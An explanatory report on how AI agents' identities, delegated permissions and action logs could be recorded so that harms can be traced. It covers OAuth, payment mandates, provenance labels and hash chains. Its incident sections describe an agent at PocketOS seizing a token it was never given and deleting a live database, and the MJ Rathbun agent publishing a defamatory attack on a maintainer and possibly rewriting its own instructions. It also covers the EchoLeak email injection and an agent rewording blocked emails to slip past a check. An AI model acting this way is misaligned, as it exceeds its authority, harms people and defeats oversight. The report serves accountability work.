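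Flanagan is wary of identifying the person behind an agent more than necessary. A service can often check that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. Anyone who could connect an agent's requests across websites would learn far more than from ordinary web tracking. Besides seeing that somebody looked at flights, they would learn that the person has a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview the employer doesn't know about.

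Chan and colleagues suggest showing different parts of an ID to different parties. A hotel might see only that a known deployer vouches for the agent, while an authority with a legal right to the user's name could obtain it. American regulators use coded customer identifiers in a similar way in their stock market database.

### Separating the person represented from the party acting

The quickest way to let an agent into an account is to give it the owner's login or token. Engineers call this impersonation. The service records everything the agent does as the owner's act, so an investigator cannot tell from those records whether the owner or the agent acted.

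*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. The scheme extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for proving who has logged in, so businesses could add it to their existing login systems.

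The paper also distinguishes local identifiers, which work only inside one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work across the internet. If an organisation keeps a table matching the two, an outsider can ask it to confirm that the agent exists.

An older standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, published in 2020, already has separate fields for the person represented and the party acting. For the shop owner's purchasing agent, it could work like this:

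1. The owner logs in, and an authorisation server issues a token for the owner.
2. The agent sends the server this token along with one that identifies the agent.
3. The server checks both, and checks that this agent may act for this owner.
4. The server issues a new token. Its "sub" field (for subject) names the owner, and its "act" field (for actor) names the agent.
5. The bank reads both fields and logs the request as coming from the agent on the owner's behalf.

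If the purchasing agent hands the job to a booking agent, another exchange puts the booking agent in the "act" field and moves the purchasing agent to a second "act" field nested inside it. An investigator can follow the handoffs in order by reading from the innermost field outward. The standard requires services to base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, so the earlier names are only informational.

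The agent's own token in step 2 is optional. If the agent leaves it out, the server may issue a token that names only the owner, which is impersonation again. So an investigator who finds no agent in the log can't assume that the owner acted in person.

South, with Nagabhushanaradhya and other colleagues, also led work on the OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). The foundation maintains OpenID Connect, and its paper concludes that current standards can handle simple cases, such as a company's agent working on the company's own systems. According to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*, the paper recommends building on proven standards such as OAuth. It ends with harder cases, including agents that delegate to other agents and agents that serve several users at once. For example, an assistant in a team's group chat may take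 requests from three colleagues with different permissions, but the "sub" field can identify only one of them.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for comments on a plan to test existing identity standards on AI agents. The plan, set out in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), covers five areas: identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to particular users, logging their actions, and tracking where prompts and other inputs came from. The NCCoE also asked how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny.

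*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November, reports that NCCoE received more than 600 formal responses. The demonstration project was still being planned then. On its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the centre offers a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis.

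The rest of NIST's output so far is guidance. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The August post criticised common bad habits, such as sharing passwords with agents. Its sequel on the principles of sound design, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October.

The project will begin with agents inside a company and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. This is a sensible place to start, because a company can control both the agent and the systems it uses, but it won't help a trade-fair organiser who hears from a stranger's agent. The US government hasn't solved even the easier problem of identifying agents inside an organisation. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes Doug Cossa as saying in August that federal agencies had no unified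 system for establishing an agent's identity.

### A credential for the trade-fair example

Suppose the shop owner had put the spending cap in a delegation credential instead of a sentence in the agent's standing instructions. The credential might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Signed by | The owner, with a private key on the owner's phone |
| On behalf of | The shop |
| Issued to | This instance of the purchasing agent, identified by its public key |
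| Permitted acts | Reserve a stand at the fair, sign the contract for it and pay for it |
| Limit | 5,000 euros for all contracts and payments together |
| Passing it on | Allowed, on the same or narrower terms |
| Expires | Friday at 18:00, or earlier if the owner revokes it |

The word "together" matters because, under a limit of 5,000 euros per payment, the agent could have paid for the 24,000 euro sponsorship in five instalments of 4,800 euros.

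The purchasing agent now hands the booking to a second agent and signs a narrower credential for it: reserve and pay for a stand, up to 4,000 euros, by noon on Thursday. The second agent asks a third to make the payment and signs a credential for up to 3,500 euros. The payment service applies the smallest limit in the chain:

effective limit = min(5,000, 4,000, 3,500) = 3,500 euros.

Similarly, an act is allowed only if every credential in the chain permits it, and the earliest expiry date applies to all of them.

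Suppose instead that the booking agent reads the organiser's email and issues the third agent a credential for a 24,000 euro sponsorship. The third agent presents all three credentials to the payment service, which checks that the owner signed the first, the purchasing agent the second and the booking agent the third. All the signatures are genuine, but the smallest limit is now 4,000 euros and the owner never permitted sponsorships, so the service refuses to pay. This check does not depend on any model understanding the cap. An investigator can also see from the refused request that the booking agent was the first to exceed the limits.

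The signatures can't ensure that each agent passes on the right permissions within the owner's limits. As *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains, cryptography can stop a later agent from widening its permissions, but a model may still be choosing which permissions to hand over.

Taking the smallest limit also fails when agents work in parallel. If the purchasing agent gives two booking agents 3,000 euros each, both credentials are within the owner's limit, but the agents could spend 6,000 between them. The payment service therefore has to keep a running total and approve a request only if

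already spent + already reserved + requested ≤ 5,000 euros.

It must also reserve the money in the same step as the check, or two requests arriving together could both pass. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that does this and then issues a credential that works only once.

Revoking permission is more complicated when an agent serves several people. If the owner and an employee have each authorised the same payment agent, cancelling the owner's permission shouldn't necessarily cancel the employee's. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that lets an agent keep its access as long as one independent line of authorisation remains. A record would then have to show which line of authorisation each payment relied on.

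Refusing the payment might not have protected the shop owner, though, because the agent could already have signed the contract, and the organiser could still demand the 24,000 euros. The contract platform would have to check the credential too, before accepting the agent's signature. Sending the credential to the organiser would also help the owner dispute apparent authority, since an organiser who had seen the limit could hardly claim to have believed the agent was authorised to spend more.

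Few agents work under such controls today. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), agents pass instructions and credentials along chains that rarely have any cryptographic verification.

### What a buyer signs in a payment scheme

Payment companies have a strong reason to adopt signed permissions, because somebody has to bear the loss when a cardholder disputes a charge. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, records the user's permission in signed statements called mandates. What the user signs depends on whether they are present when the agent makes the purchase.

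Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy "a warm coat for the mountains" for up to 150 euros. The agent finds a coat. If she is present at the purchase, the merchant signs a cart with the item and its price, and she sees the cart on her phone and approves it with her own signature. The card network and her bank receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether she was present.

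If a customer wants the agent to buy something while she is asleep, she signs an intent mandate beforehand. In the 2025 version, the mandate contains an expiry time and a description of the purchase in ordinary language, which the agent writes and the customer confirms. It can also restrict the agent to certain merchants or products. The merchant sees the mandate but not the conversation behind it. A merchant that is unsure what the customer wants can insist that she approve the final cart.

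*Provable Authority* explains that AP2 ties each mandate to the contents of the transaction with a hash and a key, and returns receipts. Nobody can therefore attach a mandate for one coat to a different purchase. Someone may still be able to reuse a mandate when many requests arrive at once, according to work by Lan and colleagues that the paper cites. Their fix makes each mandate valid for a single use.

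Mastercard introduced a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, in March 2026. It links three signed layers. The card issuer signs a credential that connects the customer to a public key. The customer then signs the final purchase. If the agent will buy alone, the customer instead signs the agent's public key and a set of constraints, such as a maximum amount and a list of merchants. The agent then signs the purchase, and anyone checking it can compare what the agent bought with what the customer allowed.

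Under Verifiable Intent, each party gets only the information it needs. The merchant sees the items in the order, and the card network sees the amount and the payee. The signed text contains a separate hash for each piece of information, so a party can hash the pieces it receives and confirm that they match what the customer signed, without seeing the rest.

Other schemes cover different parts of a purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants check that an agent is genuine, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout.

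Signatures can settle several common disputes. If the customer claims she never bought the coat, the merchant can produce the cart she signed, and she would have to argue that somebody else used her phone. If she signed a cart for 140 euros and the merchant charges 180, the signed price shows the error. If the agent, buying on its own, spends 210 euros, it has exceeded her limit, and the remaining dispute is why the merchant or the bank accepted the payment.

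The signed records are less useful when the coat itself is wrong. A signed cart proves which coat the merchant promised, but not which one arrived. Suppose instead that the agent shortened her request for a mountain coat to "winter coat, up to 150 euros" and bought a thin one meant for the city. She had confirmed that description, perhaps without noticing that it left out the mountains. All the signatures are valid and the purchase is within the limits, so the mandate proves that she permitted it. Only a record of her original words would show that she had asked for a coat for the mountains.

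Asking the customer to approve every step would catch some of these mistakes, but NIST warns in its August post of "consent fatigue", where people click "allow" by reflex. A log with 40 approvals in one afternoon is therefore weaker evidence of what the customer wanted than a log with two.

### Shared accounts and anonymous operators

All these schemes assume that an agent has its own credentials, but many people give an agent their password instead. NIST warns that this creates gaps in accountability, particularly for financial transactions and health records, where it matters most that nobody can deny what they did. The problem also arises without a shared password when a programmer runs an agent on a laptop under their own user account, because the computer attributes the agent's commands to the programmer.

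Companies can register each of their staff's agents separately, so that staff don't have to give an agent their own password. But NIST notes that a business has little control over the agents its customers use, and that work on giving those agents their own credentials, tied to a user's identity, is at an early stage. Sharing passwords with agents will probably remain common until separate credentials are just as easy to use.

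Some operators don't want to be identified. The person behind the coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 later described the setup, but anonymously. A digital signature wouldn't necessarily have identified them, because anyone can create a pair of keys. Unless somebody has checked which person or company a key belongs to, two signatures made with it show only that the same key was used both times.

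*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) relies mainly on deployers to issue IDs, but people can also run AI models on their own computers, with no company involved to issue one. Websites could refuse agents that have no ID. The paper says this is easiest for services that expect to deal only with agents. A shop that also serves people and ordinary software would find it harder, since an agent without an ID could pose as a human customer. The paper adds that attackers could steal IDs, in which case an agent's actions would be linked to an innocent user.

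### The PocketOS deletion

An agent may also find a credential that nobody gave it. This happened at PocketOS, which makes car rental software. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 24 April 2026, and the company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. Crane says the agent decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider, then searched for a token that would let it do so. It found one that PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. Crane says the company didn't know the token also allowed its holder to delete live data.

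Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any command from a person or an automated script. The token correctly linked the deletion to PocketOS, but according to both accounts, nobody at PocketOS had asked for the deletion.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, although the set-up process didn't make this obvious. Both may be partly right, since the tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where the holder can act, but apparently not what the holder can do there. Only OAuth, which Railway intended for outside apps, offered finer permissions. A token limited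 to changing domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent decided.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent the Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all the data and changed its system so that customers can undo such deletions for 48 hours.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but it should carry less weight than the log of what the agent did, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an accusing question. The confession is also not entirely accurate. The rule it quoted prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" without a request from the user. Git manages versions of code, so the rule did not literally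 cover deleting a storage volume at a cloud provider, though any sensible engineer would have understood that its purpose applied there too.

Tying the token to a private key might not have prevented the deletion. An agent that runs under a user's account can often read the same files as the user, so the agent might have found the key too. It would be safer to keep the key where the agent can't reach it, or to make the token expire soon after the domain work was finished.

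To explain a case like this, a record needs the credential's history as well as its contents: who created it, why, which agent it was meant for, and how the agent that used it obtained it. At PocketOS, that history would show that a person created a token for domain changes and that an agent later read it from a file during an unrelated task. Railway's log of a valid request could not show either event.

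## What the record must contain and where each instruction came from

A bank or a cloud provider can log only the requests that reach it. The software that runs the agent handles everything the model receives and every tool call, so it is the natural place to keep the record. A minimum record would have these fields:

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Step and time | A number that rises by one with each entry, and a timestamp |
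| Exact wording | The full text of each instruction, as the model received it |
| Author | The person, company or agent that wrote the text, and how the software knows this |
| Layer | Standing instruction, user's request, retrieved material or message from another agent |
| Version | For each standing instruction, its earlier wordings, with who or what changed it and when |
| Model and settings | The exact versions of the model and the agent software, and the settings for the run |
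| Retrieved material | Emails, web pages and files as the agent read them, with their origin |
| Tool calls | The tool, the arguments, the credential and the result |
| Approvals | What the agent asked, what the person saw, who answered and when |
| Refusals | Requests that the model, a tool or a check turned down, and what the agent tried next |
| Hand-offs | The full message to another agent, with a number that both logs share |
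| Links | The earlier entries that fed into this one |

### Instructions, versions and models

The log must record instructions word for word, because a paraphrase loses evidence. "User asked for a place at the fair" could stand for "whatever it takes", "only if it's cheap" or "never mind the limit", and a court would draw different conclusions from each. The log must also include the text as the model received it, because the surrounding software may trim or reorder what a person typed.

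*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) works out what investigators need by starting from the possible causes of an incident. It sorts these into system factors, such as training and the system prompt; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, where the agent overlooks or misreads something. It then lists the information that would help test each explanation, including prompts, outside information, reasoning traces, and the inputs and outputs of every component around the model. If a filter deletes the sentence with the spending cap before the model reads it, only a log of the filter's input and output would reveal the fault.

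The record must include a history of standing instructions because they change between tasks. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A copy of the prompt from a month earlier or later might not contain that instruction. A dated history would show who added it and when.

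Models change too, sometimes under the same name. An April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. A log with only the name "GPT-4o" would not show whether a conversation came before or after the update. Investigators who want to rerun the agent also need settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

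### What the agent read and did

In 2025 security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had failed to catch the email, but not whether the model had misidentified the hidden text as a request from the user or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. They write that to find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot took it in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces.

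The record needs a copy of what the agent read. The entry "read one email" doesn't show what the email said. A web address isn't much better, since the owner can change the page the next day or show agents something different from what human visitors see.

Tool calls need similar detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a database call but neither the query nor the data that came back. This log would score perfectly on a count of logged actions, but nobody could use it to reconstruct what happened. Ezell and colleagues would also record the state of the tool before and after the call, such as the contents of a shopping cart, and how the agent gained access, whether with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself.

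The model may receive something different from what a tool returned. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't receive all the error messages. In the trade-fair example, the software might have cut off the organiser's price list after the first page, leaving out the cheap stands on the second. An investigator who saw only the full list would conclude that the agent had ignored the cheap stands.

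Some developers also log the plans an agent considered and rejected. These plans come from the reasoning trace, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so they belong in the record as the agent's account and not as fact.

### Approvals and refusals

Ezell and colleagues' list has no separate entry for approvals, which is a gap. Nian and colleagues show why with the example of an agent that sends emails. A policy check blocks its first attempt, so the agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the check.

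They turn this into a general point about designing logs. Suppose the rule is that the agent must get the owner's approval before it signs any contract. Someone checking the log against the rule can reach one of three results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the log can't settle it. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to check the rule, here the signing, the approval and the time of each. If even one field in *F* is missing from every relevant entry, then

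result(rule, log) = undecidable,

however many entries the log has. Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result. It is a handy one, though, because a deployer can apply it before the agent runs, by writing down the rules that matter and checking that the log has a field for everything they depend on.

An approval field that contains only "yes" doesn't show what the owner approved. The owner may have tapped "approve" under "Confirm your place at the fair?" or under "Sign a contract for 24,000 euros?", so the record should keep the screen as the owner saw it. If no approval was requested, the record should contain "approval not requested", because a blank would be as ambiguous here as in a trade report. Nian and colleagues treat this ambiguity as an open problem and suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase of a task.

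Refusals are evidence of what people knew. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that responsibility depends on what each party contributed to the harm and on what it knew, or should have known, beforehand. If the payment tool refuses a payment of 24,000 euros and notifies the owner, who then raises the limit, the refusal and the new limit together are very strong evidence that the agent had authority to make the payment.

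Recording all this need not slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs, allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and logs the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers built Aegis and chose the attacks themselves, so the perfect score means little, but the true delay would have to be a hundred times the reported one before anyone noticed it. Aegis logs which program made a call but only part of the chain of people and agents behind it, which limits its use in tracing who caused a harm.

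### Links and hand-offs

An investigator usually starts from the harm and works backwards, so each entry should point to the ones that fed into it. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) provides a format for this. It extends PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for provenance, which has categories for data, the processes that use or produce data, and the people or software responsible for those processes. PROV-AGENT adds types for AI agents, tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses. A tool run links to the model calls that informed it, and each model call links to its prompt, its response and the model's settings.

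The researchers tried it on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. As the printer builds a part, a physics model simulates the options for the coming layers, a program scores them, and an agent using GPT-4o picks one. Each choice affects the next, and a part can have thousands of layers. If layer 900 comes out badly, a researcher can follow the links back to the choice, prompt or sensor reading where the error began.

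The first version stored only the agent's name and identifier, although the format can also hold software versions and configuration. A link shows only that a text was among the inputs to a model call, not that the text changed the outcome.

The link between an instruction and its source is most easily lost when one agent passes work to another. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses an outside company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request but not who started the task or how the add-on became involved. Recording a shared number in both agents' logs would restore the link, and whoever runs the coordinating software is best placed to assign it.

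The chain should end at people or companies. Hu and colleagues say that existing records focus on failures of single components and are too coarse for dividing responsibility among several parties. In their example, every add-on passes its own safety review, but the add-ons break a regulation when an agent combines them. They propose a list that matches each party to the components it built, deployed or maintains. An investigator who has traced a fault to "calendar add-on, version 2.1" could use the list to find the people or companies behind it.

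### Labelling each passage by its source

PROV-AGENT treats a prompt as a single object, but one prompt may contain the deployer's rules, the principal's request, an outsider's email and the agent's own notes. To show who told the agent what, the software has to label each passage with its source.

It should assign the label by the channel through which the passage arrived and ignore any claim in the passage about its source. An email that begins "Message from the shop owner" should still be labeled as coming from the mailbox. If one person has two roles, the label should give the role in which they wrote the passage. For example, the shop owner wrote the cap as deployer and the request as user.

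The supplier of a passage isn't always its author. If the owner pastes the organiser's email into a request, the text was supplied by a principal, the owner, but written by an outsider, the organiser. Add-ons for agents, often called skills, raise the same problem on a larger scale, because the deployer installs instructions that a stranger wrote. So each passage needs two labels, one for the supplier and one for the author. The software often can't identify the author of pasted text, and should then record "unknown" rather than guess.

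Labels in the record also serve a different purpose from the labels that the model sees. A model may ignore a marker identifying an email as untrusted and follow a prompt injection in the email. The label in the log is still correct, and an investigator can use it to find the injected passage.

The trouble starts when the agent rewrites things. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically asks the model to summarise the work so far and carries on from the summary. The agent is the author of the summary, but its content came from elsewhere. A cautious rule is that the summary inherits the labels of everything that went into it:

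sources(summary) = sources(text 1) ∪ sources(text 2) ∪ …

where ∪ means "combined with". If the agent summarises the owner's request and the organiser's email together, the summary has the labels "principal", "outsider" and "agent". After a few rounds, though, nearly every passage has every label, and the labels no longer narrow anything down. The model could mark each sentence with its source, but it might get that wrong in just the cases that matter. The safer course is to keep the original passages and link each summary to them, so that a person can compare the two. If the summary contains "the shop needs the sponsorship to get a place", the investigator can look for that idea in the owner's request, fail to find it, and then find it in the email.

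Saved memory is more dangerous because it lasts. Suppose the agent saves the note "This shop takes sponsorships at trade fairs". Next month the software loads the note along with the other standing instructions, and a sentence from an organiser's email now has the same rank as the owner's spending cap. The record therefore needs to show when the agent saved each line of memory, during which task, and what it had been reading. Nian and colleagues point out that when one agent serves several users through a shared memory, material from one user can affect another's task even without an attacker.

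Labels are lost when people copy an agent's output into reports, emails and support tickets, which keep the words but not the data about their origin. Nian and colleagues tested a partial remedy in which each agent leaves a faint statistical pattern in its choice of words, so that someone with the right key can tell which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) to the correct agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its accuracy at the level of agents was only 21% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. Even a perfect version would show only which agent wrote a sentence, not whether the owner or the organiser had given the agent the idea.

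### Four entries from the trade-fair example

Four entries from the purchasing agent's log might look like this:

| Step and time | Source and layer | Text or action | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at 13:58:02 | Owner as deployer; standing instruction | "Do not make payments above 5,000 euros." | Version 3, which the owner saved on 2 March |
| 2, at 13:58:04 | Owner as user; request | "Get us into the trade fair, whatever it takes." | Typed in the app after login |
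| 17, at 14:02:31 | Organiser, an outsider; retrieved material | "Only a few places are left. Accept the sponsorship package today to secure yours." | Read with the email tool; mail server's time 14:02:10 |
| 18, at 14:02:50 | Agent; tool call | Sign the sponsorship contract for 24,000 euros | Result: signed. Approval: not requested. Credential: owner's account. Inputs: steps 1, 2 and 17 |

The agent received the cap before the request, and the owner had not changed it since March, so nobody added it after the dispute began. The cap's exact wording leaves a loophole, because it mentions payments, whereas the agent signed a contract. A sensible assistant would not have relied on that distinction, but the owner's lawyer will want to know about it before the organiser's lawyer raises it.

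The agent signed 19 seconds after reading the email, with no step in between to look for a cheaper stand. The email may therefore have caused it to sign, but the agent may already have decided on a sponsorship by step 12, and an investigator would have to read the earlier steps to find out. If the agent had opened a price list at step 9 that included a stand for 1,800 euros, the owner's request would explain much less of what followed.

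If the software had not labelled the sources, the agent's text would contain an instruction to accept the sponsorship, with nothing to show that the owner hadn't written it.

### The MJ Rathbun case

A coding agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small code change to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The change answered a task labelled "Good first issue", according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. In February 2026, the agent looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Some of the details were invented. The agent later posted an apology.

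The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh asked whoever was responsible to come forward and say which model the agent used and what was in that file.

In the meantime the only record was the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code. Shambaugh charted it and found that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence that nobody was directing it, because the operator could have sent a one-line order at any point without it showing on GitHub. The agent's own comments didn't help. In one, it mentioned guidance from its operator but seemed to name itself as that operator.

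The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". They had supervised the agent's bug-fixing and blogging with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They had rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it to "act more professional", then left it running for six days.

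The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. But the statement Shambaugh published also contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Judging by the rest of the sentence, the operator almost certainly left out a "not". Still, the statement is the only account anyone has, and the original messages would have cleared up the ambiguity.

The operator also released SOUL.md, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, to "Champion Free Speech" and not to be an asshole. Another line begins "Don't stand down". Nothing in the file mentions attacking anyone. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added or changed. The agent might have written them itself, because the file ends with an invitation for the agent to update it.

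Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. If the agent acted without direction, either the operator wrote its combative personality or the agent drifted into it by editing its own file, perhaps after reading posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two.

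A person probably typed the free speech line, because it misspells "amendment" as "ammendment" and language models rarely misspell common words. That person may not have been the operator, since the agent could have copied the line from somewhere. The line about standing down has no similar misspelling.

The record lacks a version history of the standing instructions, with an author and a time for every line. An entry such as "5 February, 03:12, agent, after reading a Moltbook thread" would have shown that the agent added the line itself and where it may have got the idea. An entry with the operator's name would have shown that a person asked for an agent that doesn't back down. Programmers routinely keep such histories for code. A history would have worked here only if the agent and the operator had saved their changes under different accounts, because otherwise every edit would have carried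 the same name.

The file included an instruction for the agent to tell the user whenever it changed the file. A log of the agent's messages might therefore have contained a notice of each edit. But a missing notice would be weak evidence that no edit was made, because the agent followed the rule about its manners only loosely.

Even a complete history of SOUL.md would not have shown whether the operator ordered the attack. To find that out, investigators would need the messages between the operator and the agent from the eight hours before the post. Shambaugh has a point that the exact scenario hardly changes the danger to the public, since easy, untraceable harassment is a threat however it starts. But the scenario matters a good deal for the operator, because ordering the attack would show purpose, while letting an agent rewrite its own instructions unsupervised would more likely be recklessness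 or negligence.

### What current products log and disclose

The model companies may have had dated copies of MJ Rathbun's personality file, SOUL.md. Agent software normally sends this file to the model as part of the prompt, so if a company stored the prompts, anyone comparing them could have narrowed down when each line appeared. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Because the operator rotated models, each company would have had only some of the prompts, and outsiders didn't know which companies to ask.

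*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the latest broad survey of agents on the market, covers the legal terms, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation and safety of 30 widely used products. Most of the developers disclose little about safety and evaluations, though they may still keep good logs. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI, for example, can use the conversation number in a user's complaint to find the matching activity log. But the logs stay inside the company, and an injured person who wasn't the user has no conversation number to give.

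Nian and colleagues find that the tools businesses use to monitor their own agents often fail to record retries, approvals and hand-offs. They also scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 64% of them in tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. The scan left out commercial products and measured security rather than record-keeping, but the two are related because an attacker can more easily corrupt a log of unchecked inputs.

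Nian and colleagues suggest that developers publish a short form, called an "Auditability Card", with their agents. Developers would state which actions and phases of a task the system records, which rules someone could check from the log, how far back the chain of responsibility goes, what protects the record from changes, and what happens if logs are missing. On their sample card, for Aegis, Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the chain of responsibility is only partial and that there is no built-in way to recover lost logs. Disclosures like these could help a shop owner choose a purchasing agent.

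OpenAI has recommended giving users a ledger of their agent's actions, which they can check without approving every step. A ledger of actions alone would have shown the shop owner the sponsorship on the evening of the signing, perhaps in time to cancel it. It would also have needed to include the source of each instruction for the owner to see that the idea came from the organiser's email.

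## Storing the record so that it can be trusted and kept private

Whoever stores an instruction record may benefit from changing it. In the trade-fair example, the owner's standing instruction prohibited payments above 5,000 euros but didn't mention contracts. After the dispute began, the owner could add "or sign contracts" to the log, and an ordinary database might keep no trace of the edit. Engineers know how to expose such edits, but a log that nobody can alter creates a privacy problem if it contains other people's emails and someone asks to have them removed.

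### A hash chain with three entries

Tamper-evident logs rely on hashes, the short numbers also used in digital signatures. SHA-256, a very common hash function, produces a number usually written as 64 characters. It always gives the same hash for the same text, and nobody has published a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, the hash of entry *n* is

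*h*ₙ = H(text of entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Suppose the purchasing agent's log had only three entries. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Hash of the entry before | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Do not make payments above 5,000 euros." | 0000 | 7a3f |
| 2 | "Get us into the trade fair, whatever it takes." | 7a3f | c41e |
| 3 | Agent signs the sponsorship contract for 24,000 euros | c41e | 09bd |

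The owner now changes entry 1 to "Do not make payments or sign contracts above 5,000 euros." Anyone checking the log recalculates the hash of entry 1 and gets e852, but entry 2 still contains 7a3f, so the check fails there. If the owner also writes e852 into entry 2, that entry's hash changes from c41e to 5b90, and the check fails at entry 3.

A determined owner would correct entry 3 as well, which changes its hash from 09bd to d317. No later entry contains the old hash, so the rewritten log passes every check. A computer can do this in well under a second. The forgery can be detected only if somebody outside the owner's control has kept the old final hash, 09bd.

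In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) report the same weakness. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. On its own, the hash chain detected the changes at nine positions but not at the last entry.

### Merkle trees

Proving that one entry belongs to a long chain can mean working through every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries separately, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. With steps 1, 2, 17 and 18 of the purchasing agent's log, it works like this:

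- *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the hashes of the four steps.
- *ab* = H(*a*, *b*) and *cd* = H(*c*, *d*).
- root = H(*ab*, *cd*).

If the organiser's lawyer asks to see the owner's request, which is step 2, the owner hands over the text with *a* and *cd*. The lawyer calculates *b* from the text, then *ab*, then the root, and compares that root with the one an outsider has kept. The other three steps stay private.

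The number of extra hashes is about log₂ of the number of entries, so a log of 1,024 entries needs only ten. *Right to History*, a 2026 paper on recording agents' actions, cites a design by the computer scientists Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needs only three kilobytes of proof. Certificate Transparency, the public system for recording the certificates that identify websites, has used Merkle trees for billions of certificates.

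### Signatures, timestamps and outside copies

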